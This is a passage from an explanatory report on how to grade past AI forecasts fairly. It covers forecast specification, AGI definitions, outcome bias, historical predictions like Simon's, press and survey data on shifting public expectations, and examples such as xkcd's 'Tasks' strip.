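# Judging old predictions about AI: why expectations shift quickly and how to grade past forecasts fairly

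## What a forecast consists of and what it means to grade one

A forecast is a statement about the future made on a known date. Ideally it includes a probability, a deadline and a test for whether it came true. Grading a forecast means establishing what the forecaster claimed, whether it happened, how well the stated probability fits the outcome, and how another forecaster or a simple rule would have done.

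Most public forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) lack several of these parts. They come from interviews, videos, company essays and surveys, and people who return to them a few years later tend to call them naive, alarmist or prophetic based on one remembered line. Many recent forecasts concern language models, the kind of program that ChatGPT runs on. These programs learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage, which enables them to answer questions, draft letters and write computer code.

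### The parts of a forecast

A typical forecast, invented here as an example, is "AI will write most software within five years." After five years, two honest people could disagree about whether it came true, even though it sounds definite.

A forecast needs a deadline. "Within five years" runs from the day the speaker said it, so a clip that circulates without its date has no deadline. Metaculus, a website where members of the public put probabilities on future events, tells question writers in its *Question Approval Checklist* to write "September 26, 2021" rather than "in this century". Even a firm deadline can leave a forecast ambiguous. Suppose someone predicts that AI will write half of all software within five years, and it writes 52% for one month in the fourth year but 47% in the fifth. The speaker and a critic could reasonably disagree about whether the forecast came true until somebody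 settles whether it meant any moment before the deadline or the deadline itself.

The sentence also has no probability. "Will" can mean anything from slightly more likely than not to nearly certain, and hedging words are not much more precise. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* describes a workshop whose participants had to put a number on the phrase "fair chance". Their answers ran from 15% to 75%, with 60% in the middle. If the event then doesn't happen, a reader who took the phrase to mean 15% will think the forecaster was right, while one who took it to mean 75% will think the forecaster was wrong. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasters, thinks prominent pundits have learned to exploit this vagueness. In a class that Edge (2015) published, he described people who seem to take a bold position but give no conditions, time frame or likelihood, so nobody can check their accuracy.

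Nearly every word in the forecast is ambiguous. "AI" may or may not include the old editor feature that completes a half-typed variable name. If a programmer describes what she wants and then rewrites a third of the machine's draft, it is unclear who "wrote" the program. "Most" could refer to lines of code, finished programs or hours of work. "Software" could mean the products of large firms, or it could include every spreadsheet formula and throwaway script. Each reading produces a different forecast, and one could come true years before another.

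Last, someone has to be able to check whether the forecast came true. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured animal product (meat grown from cells) for less than $100. Near the end of 2021 it was quite unclear how to settle the bet, because people could disagree about what counted as "regularly" or as a restaurant, and the dispute went to an arbiter. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend catching such problems early with Tetlock's clairvoyance test, a thought experiment in which the writer considers whether a genuine clairvoyant could look into the future and answer the question definitively. One of the site's examples of a question that does poorly on this test is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" The guidelines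 also ask question writers to name a fallback in case their data source disappears.

In a more precise version of the software sentence, the forecaster might give a 40% probability, as of 1 March 2025, that language models will generate more than half of the lines of code that the 500 largest American companies add to their products during 2029. A named annual survey would settle the question, or a named engineer would if the survey had stopped. People don't speak this precisely in interviews. This version also leaves out hobbyists, small firms and every other country, so the original speaker may object that they never claimed this. For broad themes, Metaculus suggests asking several narrow questions instead of one.

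Vague predictions are hard to prove wrong, which may be part of why they are so common. Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, observed that people with confident opinions will say that AIs can never reason, but avoid saying that an AI will never beat a human at Go, since one match could refute it. To address this, he wrote a questionnaire that asks for a probability on each yes-or-no question and, for each quantity, a range that the respondent is 90% sure will contain the answer. People who turn out to be wrong can then see whether they were confident or only guessing.

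A forecast's *resolution* is the decision, by the stated test, about whether the event happened. The repaired sentence can be resolved by looking up one number in one survey, while people would have to argue about whether the original came true.

### What AI forecasts are usually about

Some forecasts concern a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems, such as solving mathematics problems or repairing faults in real programs. These forecasts are easy to resolve because the forecaster can name the test and the passing score in advance. But a benchmark is only a stand-in, since a system that solves every problem in a set of programming exercises may still write very little of the world's software.

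Other forecasts concern *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI. A working description is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but people use the term to mean quite different things. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the same system can count as AGI under one definition and fail under another, and that better evidence about what systems can do will never settle the question, because people disagree about what the term should cover.

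Two attempts to pin the word down show how far apart careful people can land. An older wording of Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* sets four tests for a single unified system:

- pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person;
- score at least 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
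- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 of its rooms on less than 100 hours of play.

If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses settle it by vote. The date that counts is the day the system and its abilities first become public.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a well-educated adult as the yardstick and borrows a psychological theory of human abilities. It divides cognition into ten areas, each worth 10%, and requires a score of 100% for AGI. One area, hearing, covers speech, rhythm and musical judgment. None of the four Metaculus tests appears to need hearing, so a system that can't hear could pass them all and count as AGI there, but score no more than 90% on this scale.

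Surveys of experts often avoid the term and ask about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI). In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents that HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and asked them to consider feasibility, not adoption. This report uses HLMI in that sense. But Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, used HLMI for a machine that can carry out *most* human professions at least as well as a *typical* human, which is a much lower bar. Anyone who finds an old remark about "HLMI by 2040" therefore has to find out which definition the speaker had in mind.

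The distinction between feasibility and adoption causes as much confusion as the definitions do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and people checked, separates three events: a capability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that developed it; people use it widely in products and workplaces; and its effects show up in productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right. In the software sentence, "AI will write" could likewise mean that AI will be able to write most software, or that it actually will.

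Outsiders often end up clarifying a vague forecast. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models, has predicted what it calls "powerful AI", which it describes as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to restate that prediction precisely enough for events to prove it true or false. This is useful, but the restated forecast is partly the interpreter's, and Anthropic could fairly object to a reading it never agreed to.

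### Most likely year and even-odds year

Many AI forecasts name a year. Two common choices are the *mode*, the single year the forecaster thinks most likely, and the *median*, the date by which they think there is a 50% chance that the event will have happened.

Suppose a forecaster gives some milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the other 47% thinly over all later years and "never". The mode, or single most likely year, is 2027. The chances add up to 45% by the end of 2029 and 53% by the end of 2030, so the median falls in 2030. A journalist who hears the mode one year and the median the next will report that the forecaster has moved the date back by three years, even though the probabilities have not changed. The forecaster also considered it 80% likely that 2027 would pass without the milestone.

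This mix-up happens in practice. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a *scenario* called *AI 2027*. A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, which need not be its author's median expectation. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group complained that several newspapers had compared its old mode with later figures based on medians, and that some had implied it was confident about 2027. It conceded that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently.

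### Three questions that graders run together

Someone who says that an old prediction "was right" may mean that the statement came true, that the probability was reasonable given the evidence at the time, or that the forecaster deserves more trust next time. These judgments often coincide, which is probably why people rarely notice that they are different.

Everyday cases pull truth and reasonableness apart.

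| | The probability was reasonable | The probability was unreasonable |
|---|---|---|
| **It came true** | A forecaster sees a storm front on the radar and gives 90% to rain by evening. It rains. | A man is 99% sure his lottery ticket will win because he dreamed the numbers. It wins. |
| **It did not come true** | A player gives five chances in six that the next roll of a fair die will not be a six. It is a six. | A driver gives 95% to reaching the airport in twenty minutes, on a road that has taken an hour every day this month. He misses his flight. |

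We learn little from the storm and the airport. People misjudge the lottery ticket and the die because the results make the lottery winner look like a prophet and the dice player look like a fool. The dice player should still give the same odds on the next roll, and nobody should buy a ticket because of the winner's dreams. The rows of the table describe the event. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance also gives a 30% chance that it won't happen, so his forecast isn't false if it doesn't.

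Nobody knows the correct odds for AI as they do for a die, so a grader has to judge whether a forecast was reasonable from the benchmark scores, funding, and arguments on each side that were available at the time. Two graders can do this carefully and still disagree. This difficulty makes it tempting to judge the quality of a forecast or decision by how things turned out instead of by what was known when the person made it, which is called *outcome bias*.

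*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) illustrates the bias with a medical case. A 55-year-old man has a heart condition that keeps him from working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician goes ahead. In one version the man recovers, and in the other he dies. The physician knew the same things in both versions, so the decision was equally good or bad in both, and a reader who rates it lower after the death shows outcome bias. This differs from *hindsight bias*, the tendency to overestimate how likely an outcome looked beforehand once it is known, because a reader who is told the risk was 8% can still think worse of the physician after the death.

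Outcomes are sometimes relevant, however, as Baron and Hershey acknowledged. If the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew, a good result is some evidence that the decision maker had useful information. For example, an AI company employee who makes a startling prediction without giving reasons may have seen an unreleased system, so it would be odd to ignore the prediction's success. A judge can also learn from outcomes over a run of similar cases, just as someone drawing card after card from an unfamiliar deck gradually learns how many of its cards are red.

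A single result should change our trust in a forecaster very little. If one forecaster gave an event a 70% chance and another gave it 60%, and the event happens, the result favours the first by a ratio of only seven to six. A long run of comparable forecasts can change our trust a great deal. Trust can also move in the opposite direction from the result. For example, a forecaster who gets the answer right can lose trust by then offering reasons that were plainly wrong when he gave them.

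*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) draws related distinctions for weather forecasts. It separates how well a forecast matches what happens from whether it reflects the forecaster's own judgment and whether it benefits the people who act on it. An executive who publicly predicts AGI in 2027 but privately expects it in 2035 has made a dishonest forecast, even if AGI arrives in 2027. A warning that a disaster has a 10% chance of happening can be valuable even if the disaster doesn't happen.

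### The steps of grading

Grading has six steps. Their order matters because a grader who already knows which reading of a vague sentence would make it true will find it hard not to choose that reading.

1. Collect the forecasts in their original wording and with their dates, including the ones that nobody remembers.
2. Interpret each one by settling its deadline, its probability, the meaning of its terms and the test that decides it.
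3. Resolve it by applying that test to what happened.
4. Score it with a formula that measures how far the stated probability was from the result.
5. Compare the score with that of other forecasters, or of a simple rule such as "nothing will change", on the same questions.
6. Infer how much weight the forecaster's next forecast deserves, given how many forecasts went into the comparison and how closely they resemble the new one.

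## How public expectations of AI are formed and why they move quickly

Most people form a view of what AI will do without carefully testing a system. Before chatbots became common, people relied mostly on researchers' promises, a few televised contests, newspapers and films.

### Promises and contests

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave a talk to operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan things like factory schedules. He had written it with Allen Newell, another founder of AI research, and a journal printed it in early 1958. The talk contained four predictions, each with a ten-year deadline, and critics of AI have quoted them ever since.

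The long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) show why Simon and Newell were so confident. Until then computers had mostly handled well-structured problems, which have a numerical goal and a known method of solution. Most of an executive's important decisions aren't like this. Somebody drafting a sick-leave policy, they pointed out, "is searching for words, not numbers". Simon and Newell thought they had begun to solve such problems with *heuristics*, rules of thumb that shorten a search without guaranteeing an answer. They had a program that looked for proofs in logic, and other groups had programs that designed small electric motors, composed counterpoint and played "a pretty fair game of checkers". Simon made the predictions despite warning his audience that successful heuristic programs were "still very few".

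| Prediction for the next ten years | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competing. | It missed the deadline by thirty years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. | It missed the deadline. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, but people had posed the problem. |
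| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value. | Nobody can settle this one cleanly, because it doesn't specify which critics or how much value. |
| Psychologists will express most of their theories as computer programs, or as descriptions in words of what such programs are like. | It failed as worded. Many psychologists borrowed the vocabulary of computing, but most did not recast their theories this way. |

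None of the four predictions has a probability, and only the chess prediction has a test that two strangers would apply in the same way. No computer had become chess champion by the 1967 deadline. In Rapaport and Simon (1998), an exchange of emails about where the chess prediction first appeared, Simon still called the four "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again for the same reasons. Perhaps he thought the direction of progress mattered more than the date.

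Some of Simon's contemporaries objected to his language more than to his dates. He had told his audience that there were now "machines that think, that learn, and that create". The mathematician Richard Bellman replied in 1958 that it was irresponsible to use such words about machines without carefully stating what they meant, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount. Listeners who hear that a machine thinks will infer the rest from what they know about people who think.

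Claims like these also grew as other people repeated them. Nobody had to lie, since people only had to drop a qualification with each retelling. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) traced the chess story in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for RAND, and called it a model for studying "the production of intellectual smog". In 1958 Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw described a chess program that they had not fully debugged but considered good in the opening. A year later the mathematician Norbert Wiener told a philosophy meeting that chess machines could meet the moves of a master game with the textbook replies, up to some point in the middle game. At the same meeting the philosopher Michael Scriven said that machines were "already capable of a good game". In October 1960 Newell, Shaw and Simon's program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice.

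Something similar happened with the theorem prediction. W. Ross Ashby, a leading researcher, wrote in a book review that a geometry program had found a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus discovered that the theorem was the schoolbook one that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, and that Pappus had published the "new" proof around AD 300. Most readers of the review would not have known this.

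Contests reached far more people than lectures and book reviews did. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a six-game chess match. In 2011 IBM's Watson beat the best human players of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. A contest is easy to report because it has a date, an admired opponent and a clear result. But it shows very little about what the machine can do outside the game.

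### Thirty years of one newspaper

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) studied what the press told people about AI, using every *New York Times* article from January 1986 to May 2016, more than three million in all. They kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", a little over 8,000. Three paid online workers read each paragraph and rated, on five-point scales, how closely it related to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was about AI's future. The workers also ticked any hopes or concerns it raised from a list that included better healthcare, lost jobs and loss of control over AI. The workers agreed 97% of the time on whether a paragraph related to AI, but only 70% of the time on whether it was optimistic or pessimistic.

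The amount of coverage fell after 1987, when funding and enthusiasm for AI collapsed, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. The overall mood was much steadier, with two or three optimistic articles for each pessimistic one.

Specific hopes and fears changed more than the overall mood. By the end of the period, the share of AI articles that raised concerns about loss of control had more than tripled since the 1980s. Worry about jobs had risen sharply and hopes for healthcare had grown, but the hope that AI would make work easier had become less common. Complaints that the field was moving too slowly peaked in 1988, when the newspaper reported that the industry had failed to deliver machines that could recognise objects or reason like a person.

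The technologies that "AI" referred to also changed. Fast and Horvitz compared the newspaper's own subject tags across five-year periods and found that AI was closely associated with space weapons in the late 1980s, chess in the late 1990s, search engines in the late 2000s and driverless vehicles after 2010. In article summaries from the 1950s, "robot" mostly meant a missile, including one that a writer called "the almost human robot of the skies". Someone who told a pollster in 1986 that AI worried them may have been thinking of missile defence, so their opinion isn't directly comparable with a worry about chatbots.

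The articles also show how a result in a game could lead to expectations about other uses of AI. Before Deep Blue's 1997 match, the newspaper reported that pundits were calling it another milestone in AI's "inexorable advance". A single sentence in a 2013 article mentioned Watson's quiz victory and then a project in which it would help doctors at the Cleveland Clinic make diagnoses.

The trends for individual concerns are less certain than the trend in volume. Fast and Horvitz counted a concern as present if even one of the three workers ticked it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it picked out didn't express the concern. Requiring two ticks removed the false alarms but missed 41% of the real cases. If workers overcounted at the same rate every year, the levels are too high but the trends still hold. Some counts are also small, with only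 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years.

A newspaper's coverage also may not match what its readers believe. To test whether the pattern extended beyond the newspaper, Fast and Horvitz trained a program to detect the loss-of-control concern and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015. The concern followed much the same trend there. This is some reassurance, but it covers only one concern over five years, on a site whose users aren't representative of the public.

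The influence of films is harder to establish. Fast and Horvitz defined the loss-of-control concern using the examples of Skynet (the computer network in the *Terminator* films) and the film *Ex Machina*. They evidently expected people to recognise the references, but a film can be well known without changing what people expect. The newspaper's coverage linked AI to science fiction most strongly in the early 1990s, well before loss of control became a common subject. That timing doesn't fit the simple story that films caused the fear, though a film could shape how people imagine a danger they first heard about elsewhere.

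### From one hard task to all the easy ones

Many of these expectations depend on an inference that works well when we judge people. If a stranger plays chess like a master, we can safely assume that he can also learn a simpler board game, read a newspaper and pick up a pawn from the floor.

A machine that can do things people find hard may still be unable to do things people find easy. The chess computer Deep Blue could not move its own pieces, so a member of the IBM team sat at the board and moved them. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this *Moravec's paradox*. One possible explanation is that seeing and walking evolved over millions of years and so feel effortless to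 us, while abstract reasoning is recent and still feels like work. If so, how hard a task feels to us is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks described the same mistake as confusing *performance*, doing a particular task well, with *competence*, the general understanding we would expect of a person who did it. His example in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015) was a program that labelled a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who could do this would also know roughly where the baby was, and would immediately see that a collage of scattered baby parts was not a baby. The program could do neither, and would have been useless for telling a robot where to hold the baby's bottle.

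Demonstrations can hide these gaps because people help the machine. In a later blog post, Brooks noted that most successful AI products have a human somewhere in the loop, perhaps the customer, whose intelligence makes up for the product's flaws. People who rephrase a question until a chatbot interprets it correctly are helping in this way, and may not notice.

Brooks wrote about the systems of 2014, and his examples are now out of date. Programs now routinely outline each object in a photograph. Inferring broad competence from good performance on one task is also less of a mistake with language models than it was with Deep Blue, because a model that writes a good letter can usually summarise an article or explain a chess opening. But this may make the remaining failures harder to predict, because a user who has had ten good answers from a chatbot has some reason to trust the eleventh, even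 if it concerns something the model does badly.

Dreyfus was concerned with a different jump, from the easy version of a task to the hard version. He thought AI research repeatedly had dramatic early success on simple problems, followed by diminishing returns and disappointment. Machine translation was his clearest example. Researchers quickly built a mechanical dictionary that converted a text piece by piece, and many came to feel that a working translator was "just around the corner". The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked in the field, later explained that they had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones, and that the few remaining ones were very hard. Five American government agencies spent about $16 million on translation over ten years, and by 1963 one leading researcher was calling the outlook for fully automatic, high-quality translation "grim".

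Forecasts of machines that read print also slipped. In 1957 a researcher expected a device within about two years that would read a whole page at a glance. Two years later Bar-Hillel, who by then was collecting other people's failed predictions, wrote that the best estimates he knew of were five years. More than five years after that, Dreyfus reported that no versatile reading machine was in sight. He compared people who claimed steady progress towards machine intelligence to the first man to climb a tree, who could have claimed tangible progress towards reaching the moon.

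Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited an AI anthology of the time, answered that intelligence was a continuum, that existing programs were at its low end, and that nobody had produced any evidence of a barrier further along. Dreyfus replied that an alchemist could have said the same about turning lead into gold. He argued that people handle context and ambiguity in ways that a digital computer cannot reproduce, and that further progress on activities such as chess would need a completely different kind of machine.

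Dreyfus was wrong about chess. Deep Blue, a digital computer, won largely by searching enormous numbers of moves, the approach he thought would run into exponential growth. Machine translation also became good enough for everyday use, although it took decades. The early difficulties were therefore weak evidence that researchers would never succeed. But Dreyfus was right that early success is weak evidence about when further success will follow, and the researchers' predicted dates were badly off.

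### What makes expectations move

Expectations of AI can change because AI itself has changed, and recently it has changed very quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When it was released in March 2026, the best leading system scored 0.50%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised in April). Another system scored about 30% in July, and OpenAI's newest model reached 62.7% in September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). A careful reader of the March results could have correctly concluded that current systems couldn't solve such puzzles, but that conclusion was out of date within six months.

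The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, also rose quickly, from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

Neither comparison is exact. A score depends partly on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test and helps it keep track of what it has done. The OpenAI model that scored 62.7% also scored 99.9% the same day with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed, so 62.7% is the fair figure to compare with other companies' models. The FrontierMath scores come from different sets of problems, because Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, found errors in many of the originals and issued a corrected set of 43 in June 2026. Those errors may have lowered the early score a little, but they can't explain a rise from 5% to nearly 98%.

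The public mostly sees products, which are released at intervals, rather than these scores. Suppose a company's systems gain two percentage points a month on some set of everyday tasks, and the company releases a new version every eighteen months. Its engineers see steady improvement, while its customers see no change for eighteen months and then a jump of 36 points. The jump seems even larger if the old version was slightly too unreliable to be worth using and the new one is just reliable enough.

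OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but software developers had been able to use the company's GPT-3 language model since 2020. ChatGPT was better at following instructions, and anyone could try it free in a web browser, so many people who had never heard of language models saw several years of progress at once. This explanation for the jump in public expectations is plausible and widely shared, but it's hard to test because few surveys asked the same people what they expected just before and just after the release.

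People may also assume that a task needs intelligence while machines fail at it, then decide that it doesn't once they succeed. This tendency is usually called the *AI effect* (*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, 2025). The computer scientist Larry Tesler is often credited with a shorter version, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Alan Turing saw part of the reason in 1948, when he wrote that we have little temptation to imagine intelligence in something whose behaviour we can explain and predict. The opposite tendency, seeing intelligence in a computer's behaviour that isn't there, is called the *ELIZA effect*, after a simple chat program of the 1960s. The same person could easily be too impressed by a new chatbot and too dismissive of it a year later.

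Most evidence for the AI effect is anecdotal. The Stanford psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin looked for stronger evidence after noticing that people discussing AlphaGo's victories tended to turn to what AI still couldn't do. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how they listed twenty human attributes. Ten were things machines also do to some degree, such as using logic and remembering, and ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour and feeling love. About 800 people then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable qualities of trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human.

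Across four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants, Santoro and Monin found that people who had read about AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human than other participants did. Santoro and Monin had also expected these readers to rate attributes that machines share, such as logic, as less essential, but the readers did not.

This fits poorly with the usual version of the AI effect, in which a task loses status once machines can do it. The experiments suggest that people give more weight to whatever machines can't yet do, without giving less to the rest. But the experiments don't settle the matter, because asking whether logic is essential to being human is different from asking whether a chess program is intelligent. Santoro and Monin also collected their data in the months before ChatGPT, and they leave open whether people who use such tools every day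 still react this way.

Even when people reclassify a task as not requiring intelligence, they aren't necessarily being unfair. In 1957 it was reasonable to think that a machine would have to be broadly intelligent to beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue showed that fast search with some expert tuning was enough, so people who then changed their minds about what chess requires had learned something. The complaint about moving the goalposts is stronger against someone who named chess in advance as the test of machine intelligence and then refused to accept the result. Few people write down their test beforehand, so it's usually impossible to tell whether they learned something or moved the goalposts.

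People also get used to technology. *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the example of Siri and Alexa, voice assistants that became so ordinary that people could see turning speech into text as just a tool and not ascribe any intelligence to the system. The paper calls the term "AI" a moving target for this reason, and notes the familiar remark, "That's not really AI, that's just...". People can get used to a technology without changing their idea of intelligence. A commuter who takes a driverless taxi every morning may still call it remarkable if asked, but he has stopped thinking about it, and if he wonders what AI will do next, he'll probably take the taxi as his starting point. The evidence for this effect is mostly argument and everyday observation.

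### Do public expectations really move quickly?

Surveys that ask comparable samples of the public the same question every year or two would help show how expectations of AI have changed. Anecdotes can't show this, because people who remember a change in mood may be remembering a change in the news they read. Surprisingly few such surveys ask when people expect AI to reach a given level of ability.

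The AI, Morality, and Sentience survey, one of the better surveys of public views on AI, questioned a nationally representative sample of American adults once in 2021 and twice in 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that between 2021 and 2023 people came to see more of a mind in AI, feel more moral concern for it and feel more threatened by it. They also came to expect sentient AI sooner, with a median guess in 2023 of five years, according to Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety*. These results are good evidence that views shifted within two years, but they can't show how much of the shift was due to ChatGPT, because much else happened in that time.

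The guesses about dates need more caution. In 2023 the median respondent expected AGI in two years but human-level AI in five. Many people use those terms for roughly the same thing, so the answers may reflect the wording as much as respondents' beliefs about the future. The medians also leave out everyone who said it would never happen. If that group grew or shrank between rounds, the median could shift even if no one else changed their estimate.

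The public's answers to other questions are very different. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, asks experts, superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) and members of the public for specific forecasts, such as the share of working hours in which people will use AI. In its first three rounds, the public predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. The public may not have one settled expectation to measure, since it expects AGI within two years but also expects AI to assist with only a tenth of American working hours in 2030.

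The panel should eventually be more useful for measuring how quickly expectations change. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's first repeated question, which was about AI's impact on society by 2040 and was originally asked in the summer of 2025. Two readings about a year apart can show that opinion moved, but not whether the change is a trend or a temporary reaction to the news.

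Public attention may also move more slowly than people close to the field expect. Forecasters overestimated how prominent a public issue AI would become in 2025, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The steady balance of optimism and pessimism in the *New York Times* also suggests slow movement, at least up to 2016.

The firmest numbers on changing expectations come from people who follow AI closely. AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly asked AI researchers when they expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and combined their answers into one date by which it has a 50% chance of arriving. Its *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) gives that date as 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in the 2022 survey. The date moved only two years earlier, but the surveys were six years apart, so the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 37.

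The date then moved abruptly to 2047 in the 2023 survey, which Grace and colleagues reported. That was twelve years earlier than in the survey just before ChatGPT came out. If specialists who already knew about language models could shift that far in about a year, the public probably shifted too. Some of the specialists' shift may reflect who answered, since the 2023 survey drew on a wider range of conferences and journals. A later round brought the date forward again, to 2042.

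Expectations can also move towards later dates. In August 2025, the median on a Metaculus question about "weakly general AI", a much lower bar than HLMI, was April 2027. By late July 2026 it was August 2028. Some of this shift is automatic, because each month that passes without the event rules out the earliest dates and pushes the median back a little. But the median moved by sixteen months in about eleven, so the expected wait grew from roughly 20 months to 25. This happened in the same year that ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from almost zero to nearly a third.

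The volunteers on Metaculus moved one way and the researchers the other, but they were answering different questions, and both could be reasonable. The same person might decide that a system able to pass a particular list of tests will take a little longer than the excitement of 2025 suggested, and also that machines able to do every human job will now arrive before mid-century instead of after it. Readers of a headline that reported only one of these changes would conclude that experts had become either more or less cautious about AI, depending on which change it reported.

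## Why videos and predictions from a few years ago look dated

A careful video about AI from 2014 can look quaint today, and viewers often take this as a sign that the speaker forecast badly. Often it only means that the technology has moved on. Material about AI ages in four ways:

- The systems in it are obsolete, such as a robot that nobody sells any more.
- Machines can now do the task that the speaker chose as an example of something hard.
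- People in the field now use different words, or build systems in a different way.
- The speaker made a claim that was false.

Only a false claim is a forecasting error. One way to check for one is to imagine the speaker re-recording the video today. If they would have to retract something, rather than just show newer systems, use a harder example or update the terms, the video contains a false claim.

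It's easy to mistake an outdated example for a false claim, because speakers use examples to stand for something larger. Jessica Taylor, who grades AI predictions every year, separated the two in advance. In 2023 she discussed a small puzzle that asked a language model for a sequence of 20 words with a particular pattern of repetitions. She wrote that she wouldn't be surprised if a model solved that exact puzzle, but that some similar problem, easy for people, would probably remain unsolved. In *2025 in AI predictions*, she graded this prediction false because she had underestimated how far language models would come. That grade is strict, since one such problem that models still can't solve would make the prediction true.

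### A research team and five years

In September 2014, the webcomic xkcd published "Tasks". In the strip, a man asks a programmer for an app that checks whether a user's photo was taken in a national park. She says this will take a few hours, since the app only has to look up a location on a map. He then asks her to check whether the photo shows a bird, and she answers, "I'll need a research team and five years." According to the caption, computer scientists can struggle to explain why one task is easy and another is nearly impossible.

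The photo-sharing site Flickr soon replied with a web page that did both jobs. Its engineers had spent about a year training a program to recognise more than 1,000 things in photographs, and it was good at recognising birds. The program was a neural network, which passes an image through a series of layers. After training on millions of images, the early layers responded to short lines and corners, later ones to eyes and beaks, and still later ones to heads and wings. The last layer produced a short list of numbers, and a separate test for each thing used those numbers to determine whether it was in the photograph.

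As a forecast, the strip was arguably wrong when it appeared, because a working bird detector already existed. But Flickr had a research team, and according to explain xkcd's *1425*, a fan site's page on the strip, the company said that the bird half had taken "less than 5 years" and still had room for improvement. The programmer's estimate was too long for someone who knew the latest research, but perhaps not for an ordinary developer starting from nothing.

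The strip's example has been overtaken, but its main claim, which is in the caption, has held up. Willison (2024), in *XKCD 1425 (Tasks) turns ten years old today*, noted that checking for a bird had gone from doctoral-level research to trivially easy, but that the key idea "still very much stands". A cartoonist could make the same joke today by changing only the second request.

Flickr's reply has aged too, but for a different reason. Everything Flickr's engineers claimed about their program can still be true, but the method has changed. A developer today would probably send the photo to a general model and ask, in ordinary English, whether there's a bird in it, rather than train a separate test for each kind of object.

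The xkcd strip's hover text describes a real forecasting error. In the 1960s, according to xkcd, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky gave a couple of undergraduates a summer to make a computer identify objects through a camera, and expected them to finish. Half a century later, people were still working on it.

### A foot on the scale

In *The state of Computer Vision and AI* (2012), Andrej Karpathy described a photograph that he found both funny and discouraging. He was then a doctoral student and later ran AI at the carmaker Tesla. In the photograph, a man is weighing himself while President Barack Obama, behind him, secretly presses a toe on the scale, and the people around them laugh. Several of the people in the picture appear only as reflections in mirrors. To get the joke, a viewer has to pick out the scale from a few white pixels, know that pressing on it raises the reading, realise that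 the man can't see the foot, and guess that the number will dismay him.

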